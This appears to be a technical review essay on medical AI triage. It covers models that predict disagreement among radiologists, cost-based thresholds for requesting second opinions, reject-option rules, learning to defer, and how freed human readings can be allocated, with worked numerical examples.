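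If anything, this comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The calculation for the sampled doctors used the adjudicated grade, which no model had, and the doctors' own grades were part of the target ranking.

Predicting the exact disagreement score worked poorly, so Raghu and colleagues cut the scores at 0.3 and trained the model to separate high from low. Most images had at most three grades, so any split among them gave a score above 0.3. The model therefore learned to predict whether a small panel would split, which happens more often than two doctors disagreeing. For yes-or-no answers, a panel of three splits exactly one and a half times as often as a pair. If two doctors would disagree about an image 20% of the time, three would split 30% of the time. A tool that asks for a second opinion above a threshold of 25% would then ask for one on this image, even though the chance of two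 doctors disagreeing is below the threshold. The proof that the direct route is unbiased does not cover this simplified target, so a hospital should recalibrate the output on pairs of readings before comparing it with a threshold.

### What an AUC of 78% means for a user

An AUC alone doesn't determine how many disputed images a model will find, but we can estimate the number roughly with the standard assumption that the model's scores for disputed and undisputed images follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the doctors dispute 200 of 1,000 images, in line with the retinal data, and the tool accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%.

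With the direct model, at an AUC of 78.1%, the tool would make about 165 requests. About 85 would concern a real disagreement and 80 would not, and the tool would miss 115 of the 200 disputed images. Choosing 165 images at random would find 33 disputed images, while the ordinary classifier would find about 69 and the strengthened one about 80. The direct model is therefore worth having, but a hospital would gain much more by replacing random requests with either kind of model than by choosing the direct model over a good classifier.

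A low AUC can also result from the test itself. Whether two doctors disagree on a particular day is partly luck, which no model can predict. Suppose the chance that two doctors disagree is 10% for half of all cases and 35% for the other half. A model that sorted every case into the correct half would still have an AUC of only 0.68, because the doctors would agree on most of the difficult cases. This may be why the retinal models did better on the adjudicated images than on the main test set. With more than ten grades per image, the measured disagreement depends less on who happened to do the grading.

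### Newer predictors of disagreement between readers

Much recent work still estimates disagreement from a classifier's uncertainty, often measured by its confidence. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with disagreement among people who labelled pictures of everyday objects and facial expressions. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the object pictures and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models gave the same answer while the people were divided.

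The 50.4% sounds worse than it is. About 51 people labelled each object picture, and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement. If each person carelessly mislabelled 1% of pictures, about 40% of the pictures would have at least one dissenter. The models had also learned from one label per picture, so their training data didn't show where people disagree. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) addresses this second problem by fine-tuning a medical model on labels that combine several experts' answers. However, Raghu and colleagues had already trained their classifiers on the spread of doctors' grades, and predicting disagreement directly still worked better.

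In pathology, estimating disagreement from a classifier's uncertainty has given more encouraging results. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model's uncertainty rose with the number of pathologists who dissented. The software in *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) estimates the share of lung-tumour cells that carry a protein used in choosing treatment. The software's uncertainty correlated with disagreement among pathologists, and when it referred the most uncertain slides for review, pathologists disagreed less about the remaining slides.

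Some researchers run several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, pointed out early on that if every model gives a probability of 0.5, the models agree perfectly about a case that is about as uncertain as it can be. Singh and Pakrashi found that comparing models only modestly improved the match with human disagreement. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, tested a related measure, the difference between the software's scores for two images of the same patient. Adding this difference to the software's confidence in the average score did not clearly improve the ranking of its errors.

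Sharma and colleagues made the largest recent attempt to predict disagreement directly. They collected 103,592 readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with 2 to 36 readers per image. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to predict disagreement from the X-ray alone. On 300 new X-rays, the average predicted disagreement between readers was 36.0%, and the observed average was 31.8%. For disagreement between readers and three AI models, the predicted average was 35.1% and the observed average was 32.3%.

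The close averages don't show how well the model predicts disagreement on individual X-rays, since a model that answered "36%" every time would do equally well. The breakdown by finding is more informative, and its results for disagreement between readers are disappointing. Readers disagreed least about whether an X-ray had no abnormal finding (26.4%), but the model predicted its highest rate for that category (39.2%). Across the nine categories reported, the correlation between predicted and observed rates is about −0.3 for disagreement between readers and about 0.9 for disagreement between readers and AI. Nine averages are not much evidence, and observed rates varied less across findings for disagreement between readers. Still, the model seems to have learned where AI disagrees with radiologists much better than where radiologists disagree with each other. Sharma and colleagues report no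 AUC that would show how well it ranks individual X-rays.

The same data show that disagreement among AI models is a poor guide to disagreement among human readers. The three models disagreed about a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 20.9% of comparisons, while the readers disagreed in 37.6%. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses air, the models disagreed in 52.9% and the readers in 30.8%.

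Fully qualified radiologists produced only about a third of the readings, and trainees produced most of the rest. A model trained with these readings as labels may predict where an inexperienced reader would go wrong, which is useful if trainees sign reports but less useful if every second reader is a consultant. All the readers could also open the original report after about two minutes, so their judgements were not completely independent.

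Disagreement about the outline of a skin lesion can be partly predicted from the image. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025) gathered 5,111 outlines of 2,394 lesions and measured how far the outlines of each lesion overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Their best model predicted the overlap with an average error of 0.108 and, judging by its squared error, accounted for a little under half of the variation between lesions. It was less accurate for malignant lesions, where people agreed less and disagreement is more dangerous. Its average error was 0.127 for those lesions and 0.103 for benign ones.

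Predicting disagreement about text has proved harder. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes such work as relatively scarce. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined six text features and found that only length predicted disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Simple features such as word counts predicted disagreement with an AUC of 0.58. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a model with that AUC would find only about 16% of disagreements at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.485. Because 94% of the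 cases had exactly two judges, whether a case counted as a disagreement depended partly on luck, which must have lowered both AUCs. But if the embeddings had contained a strong signal, they would still have scored above chance.

The same study suggests one cause of disagreement that a tool could act on. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or was unclearly phrased, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if the pattern also holds in hospitals, a missing fact would help more than a colleague's opinion in some of the cases where predicted disagreement between experts is high. For example, a tool that retrieved the patient's previous scan might make a second reading unnecessary.

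## Setting the threshold from costs and capacity

Suppose a model estimates a 15% chance that a colleague would read an X-ray differently from the radiologist in charge. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, whether the tool should ask for the colleague's opinion also depends on the cost of obtaining it, how much it would improve the decision, and how serious a mistake would be. Once a hospital quantifies these factors, it can use a short calculation to find the probability of disagreement above which the tool should ask.

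### When a request is worth its cost

Let p be the predicted disagreement between a colleague's judgement and the decision the radiologist would make without the colleague, having seen the tool's recommendation. Let r be the chance that a disagreement leads her to change a wrong decision to a right one, and w the chance that it leads her to change a right decision to a wrong one. Both r and w are shares of the disagreements, not of all cases. In the remaining disagreements, her final decision is as right or as wrong as it would have been without the colleague.

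A request therefore prevents an error with probability pr and causes one with probability pw. If an error costs L and a request costs c, the tool should ask when

p(r − w)L > c

or, provided that r is larger than w, when

p > c / ((r − w)L)

If c = 1 and L = 40, an error is as bad as losing 40 second readings. With r = 0.45 and w = 0.20, each disagreement is worth 0.25 × 40 = 10 readings on average, so the tool should ask when the probability of disagreement is above 0.10. At 15%, it should ask, because the expected benefit is 1.5 readings and asking uses only one. If w rises to 0.40, a disagreement is worth only 2 readings and the threshold rises to 0.50. Once w reaches r, asking is never worthwhile, however likely the disagreement or serious the error.

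This derivation is original, although it uses only textbook decision theory. It assumes that the predicted disagreement is well calibrated and that a colleague who agrees leaves the decision unchanged. It also assumes that r, w and L are the same for every case, which is rarely true, and that every request costs the same, whether or not the colleague disagrees. If settling a disagreement costs an extra amount a, the threshold becomes c / ((r − w)L − a), so a discussion that costs as much as two readings would raise it from 10% to 12.5%.

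The values of r and w depend on the radiologist as well as her colleague, because they describe what happens to the final decision. If she never changes her mind, both are zero and every request is wasted. *PACT* (2026) describes a robot assistant that asks a human when an estimated probability exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the formula above at the other extreme, with r = 1 and w = 0. With the costs in the example, that threshold would be 2.5%.

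Specialists can come fairly close to this ideal. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites three studies in which the second opinion was better in 83%, 84% and 94% of discrepant cases. If the first radiologist always adopted the specialist's reading, and one of the two was always right, the first study would give an r of 0.83, a w of 0.17 and an asking threshold of about 4%. But a specialist isn't always more accurate. In a study of 485,661 chest X-rays that Geijer and Geijer include, chest radiologists made as many wrong diagnoses overall as their colleagues, though fewer obvious errors.

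A hospital can estimate r and w by adjudicating past disagreements, but it needs many of them. Suppose it adjudicates 100 and finds that 45 led to an error being corrected and 20 led to a new error. The estimate of r − w is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.40, so the asking threshold could lie between 6% and 25%. This uncertainty affects the threshold more than the choice between valuing an error at 40 readings or 50.

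When a tool moves between settings, its threshold for escalating a case should still depend on how serious an error would be. If an error is four times as serious in the emergency department, the threshold there falls from 10% to 2.5%. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system is badly built if its escalation threshold can't change with the stakes.

### Why the most disputed cases can be the wrong ones to ask about

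Raghu and colleagues present their disagreement model as a way to find the patients who would benefit most from a second opinion. This assumes that r − w in the formula doesn't shrink as p grows, but in some cases it shrinks to zero.

If experts split evenly between "positive" and "negative" on an X-ray, predicted disagreement between two of them is at its maximum of 50%. When two of them disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the radiologist always defers to her colleague, r and w are both 0.5. If she defers half the time, both are 0.25. Either way, r − w is zero, so requesting a second opinion has no benefit in the case with the highest predicted disagreement.

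This holds for any case, even an easy one, on which the two experts are equally accurate and judge independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A second opinion from an equally accurate expert therefore helps only if something resolves the disagreement better than chance, such as arbitration or a discussion that brings out a missed detail.

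Suppose a third, equally good radiologist settles every disagreement. The benefit now depends on what share of experts would read the X-ray correctly.

| Experts who read the case correctly | Chance that two disagree | Net errors prevented per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 18% | 7.2 |
| 79% | 33% | 9.6 |
| 60% | 48% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 48% | −4.8 |

The benefit of a second opinion peaks when two experts would disagree about a third of the time, then falls as disagreement becomes more likely. A disagreement model predicts the same disagreement for a case that 60% of experts get right as for one that 40% get right, but a second opinion prevents errors in the first case and causes them in the second. An asking rule that uses this model therefore relies on there being few cases that most experts get wrong.

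A colleague's opinion can also be informative without changing the decision. Suppose a hospital orders a follow-up scan whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/6, because it considers a missed disease five times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist puts the probability at 60%, then lowers it to 30% after her colleague dissents. Both figures exceed 1/6, so the patient gets the scan either way.

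*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the original action after hearing the answer. If no possible answer would change the action, the value is zero. Shah, Mandal and Azhar measured how often this happens with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, on 500 images and five findings. For each radiologist and finding, they used a statistical model to combine the classifier's probability with the radiologist's answer, and they took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth.

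Among the tenth of cases on which the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most, the radiologist's answer had no value in 11.2% when both kinds of error were equally bad, which put the boundary for action at 1/2. The share was 28.3% with a boundary of 1/6, and 97.4% when a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, which put the boundary at 5/6. Few of the classifier's probabilities were near 5/6, so even a flat contradiction from the radiologist seldom moved the combined probability across it.

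This experiment added a radiologist to software, whereas a second opinion adds another radiologist to one who has already seen the software's answer. The experiment also used a statistical model to combine the radiologist's and software's answers, while a person might overreact to a colleague's dissent. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rank cases by disagreement alone when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

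### Chow's rule and the probability of error

The classic threshold for withholding an answer uses the probability of error instead of the probability of disagreement. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the version given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system gives its best answer if the expected loss from that answer is below a fixed cost of rejection, and rejects the case if it is above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of "positive" is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects the case if it is in between.

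Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, regardless of whether the person who receives the case is more likely to get it right. For second opinions, this does no harm if the colleague is equally reliable on every case. A perfect colleague disagrees exactly when the radiologist is wrong, so the probability of disagreement equals the probability of error. If the colleague is wrong on 10% of every kind of case, independently of the radiologist, the two probabilities differ but rank the cases in the same order. In that case, if c = 1, L = 40 and the radiologist always adopts her colleague's answer, the threshold on the probability of error is 12.5%, which selects the same cases as a threshold of 20% on the predicted probability of disagreement.

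The rules differ when the colleague's reliability varies. In the three invented cases below, errors are again independent and the radiologist always adopts the answer she receives.

| Case | Radiologist wrong | Colleague wrong | Predicted disagreement | Net errors prevented per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease that the colleague knows well | 40% | 10% | 42% | 30 |
| Blurred image | 40% | 40% | 48% | 0 |
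| Fracture that nearly everyone misses | 90% | 90% | 18% | 0 |

With a 12.5% threshold on the probability of error, the tool would ask for a second opinion on all three cases. With a 20% threshold on predicted disagreement, it would skip the fracture, sensibly, since the colleague would miss it too. But it would rank the blurred image above the rare disease, even though only the rare disease is worth a request.

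*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for pairs of AI models, where a cheap model can pass a case to an expensive one. It proves that the best rule is to pass a case on when the gain in the chance of a correct answer exceeds the cost. Using only the cheap model's confidence works equally well if that confidence ranks cases in the same order as the gain. It can fail if the expensive model is good at only some cases, or if the correct answers are so noisy that both models can only guess. The rare disease and the blurred image are medical examples of these failures.

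*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to advice. It shows that a source of advice is worth acquiring for a given expert exactly when it is expected to reduce loss by more than its fee. The method learns how often an expert is wrong alone, and how often an alternative is wrong when that expert is right and when they are wrong. In the paper's example, the expert is wrong 20% of the time. The alternative is wrong on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those they get wrong. It therefore corrects 8 cases in 100 and spoils 8, for no net gain.

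These two figures correspond to pr and pw, estimated for each case without a separate disagreement model. If a hospital has enough adjudicated cases, estimating them this way is better than predicting disagreement. Otherwise, the hospital can use p with average values of r and w.

### Separate thresholds for positive and negative recommendations

A missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm. Write M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that the radiologist would otherwise follow the tool. If it recommends "negative", a dissenting colleague can prevent a miss or cause a false alarm, so the tool should ask when

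p(rM − wF) > c

If it recommends "positive", the costs change places, and the tool should ask when

p(rF − wM) > c

If r, w and c stay at 0.45, 0.20 and 1, and a miss costs 80 readings and a false alarm 40, the asking threshold is 1/28 (3.6%) for negative recommendations and 1/2 (50%) for positive ones. If a miss costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm, the tool should never ask about a positive recommendation, because talking the radiologist out of a correct one would do too much harm.

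In practice, r and w will also differ between the two kinds of recommendation. A hospital that worries about missing disease may set its tool to recommend "positive" at fairly low probabilities. Many of those recommendations will be false alarms, and a colleague who disagrees with a positive recommendation will usually be right. If r were 0.60 and w were 0.05 for positive recommendations, the threshold for them would fall from 50% to 5%. The hospital therefore has to count corrected and spoiled decisions separately for each kind of recommendation.

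Breast screening shows how lopsided the counts can be. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who didn't see each other's verdict. The programme called a woman back for tests if either radiologist recommended it. The second radiologist added 612 women whom the first had cleared, and 82 of them had cancer. For a negative first reading, r was therefore 0.13 and w was 0.87.

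If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, these second readings did far more harm than good. They did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and that leaves out the work of the 96,085 readings it took to find the 82 cancers. If a false alarm costs as much as 50 readings, double reading breaks even when a missed cancer costs as much as about 1,500 readings. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth going to the radiologists, so a reading cost at most about €3.30, and 1,500 readings at most about €5,000. A missed cancer plausibly costs more than that, which fits the researchers' conclusion in favour of double reading. They also caution that some of the small, slow-growing tumours might never have harmed the women.

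When the first reading was positive, a second reading could not change the decision, because one positive reading was enough to call a woman back. Both r and w were therefore zero, and an asking rule would have avoided all 2,928 of these second readings.

A different way of settling disagreements would have given different values. At the English screening service that Garnett (2011) audited in *Arbitration cancers*, a third reader settled 5,635 disagreements and sent only 1,519 of the women for further assessment, which found 128 cancers. Such arbitration prevents many false alarms but requires a third reading for every disagreement.

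Separate thresholds can help even when the costs are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a threshold for each class. A model that underestimates the probability of disagreement on negative recommendations could also need a separate threshold for them.

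### When reader time is fixed

Many departments would struggle to estimate the harm an error causes, but they know how many second opinions their radiologists can give. The tool can rank cases by expected benefit, p(r − w)L, and request second opinions on the highest-ranked cases, up to that number.

Suppose a department reads 1,000 X-rays a day and has time for 60 second opinions. If L, r and w are the same for every X-ray, the tool asks about the 60 with the highest predicted disagreement. Suppose the lowest of those 60 has a predicted disagreement of 32%. With the values from the first example, a second opinion on that X-ray has an expected benefit of 3.2 units, where one unit is the cost of a colleague's reading. The capacity limit therefore has the same effect as raising the cost of a reading from 1 unit to 3.2. If the department could buy extra readings for less than 3.2 units each,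 it should.

X-rays arrive one at a time, so the tool needs a cut-off set in advance. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) studied software that can request a human's input on a limited share of cases. They proved that the best policy is to ask only where the expected reduction in loss exceeds a fixed quantile of its distribution. If the limit is 6% of cases, that quantile is the 94th percentile, which the department could estimate from recent weeks' cases. The cut-off can't go below zero, so the tool doesn't send readers cases where their input is expected to do harm, even when they have time to spare.

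Limiting the share of cases passed on and setting a cost for each one lead to the same rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, every such limit has an equivalent cost per case. Franc and colleagues prove a similar result for rejection. Fixing the cost of rejection, the error rate among answered cases or the share of cases answered always leads to a threshold on expected loss, though the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly on the threshold.

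*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that under a fixed budget the tool only has to rank cases, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters, though, when the benefit of a disagreement differs between cases. With the thresholds for unequal errors above, a disagreement is worth 28 readings on a negative recommendation and 2 on a positive one. A negative recommendation with a 5% chance of disagreement (worth 1.4 readings) therefore ranks above a positive one with a 50% chance (worth 1.0). If the true chance for the negative recommendation were 3%, that order would be wrong.

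Reading times vary too, and a scan with a large expected benefit may take up time that would do more good on other scans. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) gives the general rule for a budget. A case should be selected if its value per unit of the scarce resource exceeds a threshold that reflects how scarce the resource is. Suppose a second reading of a CT scan is worth 12 units and takes 15 minutes, while one of an X-ray is worth 4 units and takes 2 minutes. The CT scan yields 0.8 units a minute and the X-ray yields 2, so the readers should do the X-rays first.

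Shah and colleagues compared ranking cases by expected benefit with simpler rankings. With equal error costs and capacity for 10% of cases, their ranking added 88 correct decisions per 1,000 cases. Choosing the cases closest to the boundary for action added 74, and choosing at random added 39. Because random choice added 39 correct decisions from 100 chosen cases, the software was wrong on at least 39% of cases, so a better tool would leave less to gain. With a boundary of 5/6, no ranking helped much, because hardly any reading could change the action.

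*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) arrives at the simpler rule of reviewing the cases whose probability is closest to 0.5. Its model assumes that reviewers identify every negative case correctly. The cases on which the software is least certain are the best ones to send to perfect reviewers, but they may be the worst ones to send to reviewers who are as uncertain as the software.

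The price of reader time also changes during the day. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts while other work waits. The team should check a draft when its risk of error exceeds the price of reader time divided by the product of the cost of an error and the effectiveness of checking. The price depends on the queue because each minute of checking delays all the work behind it. In the paper's example, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. Checking takes longer, the queue grows, and the price roughly triples. This raises the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%, so the team lets more moderately risky drafts through unchecked, even though such drafts have become more common.

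Adjusting the threshold to the workload is efficient within the model, but a hospital might reasonably reject it because a patient scanned on a busy afternoon would be less likely to get a second opinion than an identical patient scanned on a quiet morning. A fixed threshold treats both patients alike but lengthens the queue on the busy afternoon.

Long queues also tire people, which may reduce r − w. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a system to assign cases within upper and lower workload limits when human accuracy changes with the work already done. If fatigue cut r from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised w from 0.20 to 0.25, the asking threshold in the first example would rise from 10% to about 17%.

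### Does a stricter threshold leave better decisions behind?

Lowering the asking threshold sends more cases to a colleague, but it doesn't necessarily make the cases left to the radiologist alone safer. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when it does, for systems that act on their own output if their confidence is high enough and otherwise fall back on something safer, such as manual review.

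The theorem requires that there be no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence whose cases are more accurate, on average, than all the cases above them. Raising the confidence threshold past a band removes its cases, and removing a group raises an average only if the group was below it. Raising the threshold past an inversion zone therefore makes the remaining decisions less accurate, on average. For an asking rule, low predicted disagreement takes the place of high confidence.

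Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| Predicted disagreement | Cases | Wrong decisions without a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 18 (3%) |
| 10–20% | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| 20–30% | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Above 30% | 100 | 20 (20%) |

If the tool never asks for a second opinion, 5.6% of decisions are wrong. If it asks above a threshold of 30%, the error rate among the remaining cases falls to 4.0%. Lowering the threshold to 20% raises that rate to 4.25%, because the tool sends out 100 more cases, nearly all of which were decided correctly. Lowering it to 10% reduces the rate to 3.0%. The cases between 20% and 30% might include X-rays on which many radiologists are too cautious, while the tool and the radiologist who follows it are usually right.

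The theorem covers only the decisions that remain. A low error rate among them doesn't show that the requests helped, since that depends on r and w. Steady improvement can also be of little practical use. Doku tested a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. As the confidence threshold rose, the model's accuracy never fell, going from 34.8% on all stays to 98.6% on the 0.9% of stays with the highest confidence. At 86.4% accuracy, people still had to review 92% of all stays.

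Doku's example of failure is a system that predicted later film ratings from earlier ones and measured confidence by the number of past ratings for the user and the film. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. These differences are small, and most of the evidence for the failure comes from this dataset, but the explanation is convincing. Counting past ratings identifies cases with too little data, which Doku calls structural uncertainty, but misses users whose tastes have changed, which is contextual uncertainty. The tastes of a user with a long history can change as much as anyone's.

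Resetting the threshold on recent data didn't help because the confidence scores ranked the cases in the wrong order, which changing a threshold can't fix. The average error at 15% abstention was 1.032 with regular updates and 1.028 without. Measuring how far five separately trained models disagreed worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one slight reversal. A hospital that replaces its scanners could face the same ranking problem. If its disagreement model learned which images radiologists disagreed about using the old scanners, the hospital may have to retrain it on new readings, because adjusting the asking threshold would change how many cases the tool sends without correcting their ranking.

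## When the tool should withhold its own answer

Some errors come from the tool itself. If it marks a skin fold as a collapsed lung and the radiologist believes it, a colleague might correct her, but leaving the mark off the image would prevent the error without taking up anyone else's time. This is a reason to leave the image to the radiologist, and how strong a reason depends on how often she and the tool are each right on such images.

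### Comparing the human with the model

In the basic form of learning to defer, either software or a person gives the final answer on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count an error whenever the one who answers is wrong. They prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it gives the human every case x for which

P(human is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

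Here x is the information available to the model. The human may know more, such as the patient's history, and that knowledge raises the left-hand side. If a human reading has a cost, the human's advantage must also be large enough to offset it.

In the two invented cases below, the answers are yes or no and everyone's errors are independent.

| | X-ray taken at an odd angle | Faint opacity behind the collarbone |
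|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 70% | 80% |
| Radiologist is right without the tool | 97% | 65% |
| Two radiologists would disagree | 6% | 46% |
| A radiologist would contradict the tool | 31% | 41% |
| Learning-to-defer rule | Hand over | Keep the tool's answer |

The rule recommends handing over the image taken at an odd angle, where two radiologists would almost always agree, but not the image with the opacity, where they would often differ. Disagreement with the tool is also higher for the opacity, so it doesn't separate the cases correctly either. A model of disagreement therefore can't be used to decide when to hand over a case, however accurate it is. That decision requires estimates of who is right, which have to come from adjudicated answers or some other record of the truth.

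### When the human decides either way

When a radiologist must sign every report, the relevant comparison is between her accuracy when she sees the tool's answer and her accuracy when she doesn't. A short calculation connects this comparison to the learning-to-defer rule.

Let h be her accuracy without the tool and m the tool's accuracy. Suppose that when her own reading differs from the tool's answer, she switches to the tool's answer with probability q. Switching helps when she was wrong and the tool was right, and harms when it was the other way round. The second situation is more common than the first by exactly h − m, so

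accuracy with the answer in view = h + q(m − h)

If q is the same in both situations, showing the answer raises her accuracy when the tool is more accurate than she is and lowers it when the tool is less accurate. The learning-to-defer rule still gives the right choice, but the choice affects her accuracy less because she ignores some of the tool's answers. With q = 0.5, seeing the answer lowers her accuracy on the odd-angle X-ray from 97% to 83.5% and raises it on the opacity from 65% to 72.5%.

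A good radiologist will resist wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes it safer to show her the tool's answer. On the odd-angle X-ray, she is right and the tool is wrong in 29.1% of cases, while the tool is right and she is wrong in 2.1%. Seeing the tool's answer would help her only if she were more than about 14 times as likely to accept a correct answer as to accept a wrong one. If she were right 85% of the time and the tool 80%, about 1.4 times as likely would be enough. Being slightly less accurate than the radiologist is therefore a weak reason to hide the tool's answer.

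For the opacity, showing the tool's answer helps more than asking a colleague. Showing it prevented 7.5 errors per 100 cases and took no extra readings. Suppose that, after the radiologist has seen the tool's answer, an equally skilled colleague reads the image without it, and a third radiologist settles any disagreement. Accuracy rises from 72.5% to 75.2%, which prevents 2.7 errors per 100 cases but takes about 143 extra readings. If preventing one error justifies 40 readings, preventing 2.7 justifies only about 110. A chest specialist who was right on 90% of such opacities would be well worth asking, as long as the radiologist adopted the specialist's answer.

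### Training a system to defer

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two ways to train tools that can defer. Single-stage training fits the predictor and the deferral rule together, while two-stage training fits only the deferral rule, using a predictor that is already fixed. A hospital that buys its tool from a vendor will usually be limited to two-stage training.

Mozannar and Sontag's method is single-stage. It treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Each training case rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer, and also for putting probability on "defer" if the human got that case right:

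loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − [human was right] × log(share of "defer")

The bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data, a model trained this way would give its best answer for the odd-angle X-ray a share of 0.70/1.97, or 0.36, and "defer" a share of 0.97/1.97, or 0.49. Because the share for "defer" is larger, the model would defer, as the rule requires.

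A simpler method trains the model alone, estimates separately how often the human is right, and compares that with the model's own chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can waste a model of limited capacity. In their example, the human classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on both. A model trained jointly with the rule for when to defer can ignore the larger group, learn the smaller one well and leave the rest to the human. A hospital with a finished tool can't train it this way, but it can still learn where the tool is weak.

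### Spending the readings that automation frees

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, by Raghu and colleagues, proposes a framework in which a hospital has a fixed number of human readings and may divide them unevenly among cases. The algorithm handles some cases alone, and the readings this frees become extra opinions on the others. Suppose a department has 1,000 readings for 1,000 images and leaves 700 images to the algorithm. Each of the other 300 images gets three readings, the 100 readings left over go to the images ranked hardest, and the majority view decides each case.

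Write g(x) for the algorithm's expected error on image x and f(x, k) for the expected error of k doctors. The aim is to minimize the sum of g over the automated images and f over the rest, without exceeding the budget. Once the department has fixed the share to automate, and every remaining image gets the same number of readings, it should rank the images by

f(x, k) − g(x)

and automate those with the highest values, where doctors would do worst relative to the algorithm.

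Comparing the algorithm with several doctors can reverse the basic rule's decision. Suppose the algorithm is wrong on 10% of a certain kind of image and a single doctor on 15%. The basic rule would leave these images to the algorithm. But a majority vote of three doctors whose errors are independent would be wrong on only 6%, so the images should go to the doctors if enough readings are available. Doctors who tend to make the same mistakes would gain less from voting.

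Raghu and colleagues tested this on the task of judging from the retinal photographs whether a patient needed a specialist. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. The best split between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, or five fewer errors per 1,000 images than full automation. A single doctor was less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, so much of the benefit probably came from the extra opinions.

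The researchers ranked the images once using predictions from two small networks, one for the doctors' errors and one for the algorithm's, and once using the true error rates, calculated from the adjudicated grades. Both rankings beat full automation and an equal spread of doctors' readings, and the ranking based on true rates did significantly better than the other. In the paper's introduction, the researchers attribute the 3.5% to "optimal triage" without stating which ranking produced it. It is safest to treat 3.5% as a best case, because a hospital never knows the true rates for a new patient and the researchers found the best split by scoring different splits on the same images used for testing.

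The network for doctors' errors learned to predict disagreement between doctors, measured by whether two halves of the doctors' grades for an image would give different majority verdicts. The network for the algorithm's errors learned to predict when the algorithm would differ from the doctors' majority. Neither learned from adjudicated grades, so if nearly all doctors misread an image in the same way, it would look easy for doctors, and an algorithm that read it correctly would appear to be wrong.

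The framework can also count an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's. Even with a heavy penalty, the algorithm can still handle some images alone if it makes no errors on an identifiable group of them. When Raghu and colleagues ranked images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the first 35%. When they ranked images by the predicted difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error rates, it made none on the first 44%. Both rankings could be computed for new patients, but the researchers needed the correct answers to see where the errors began.

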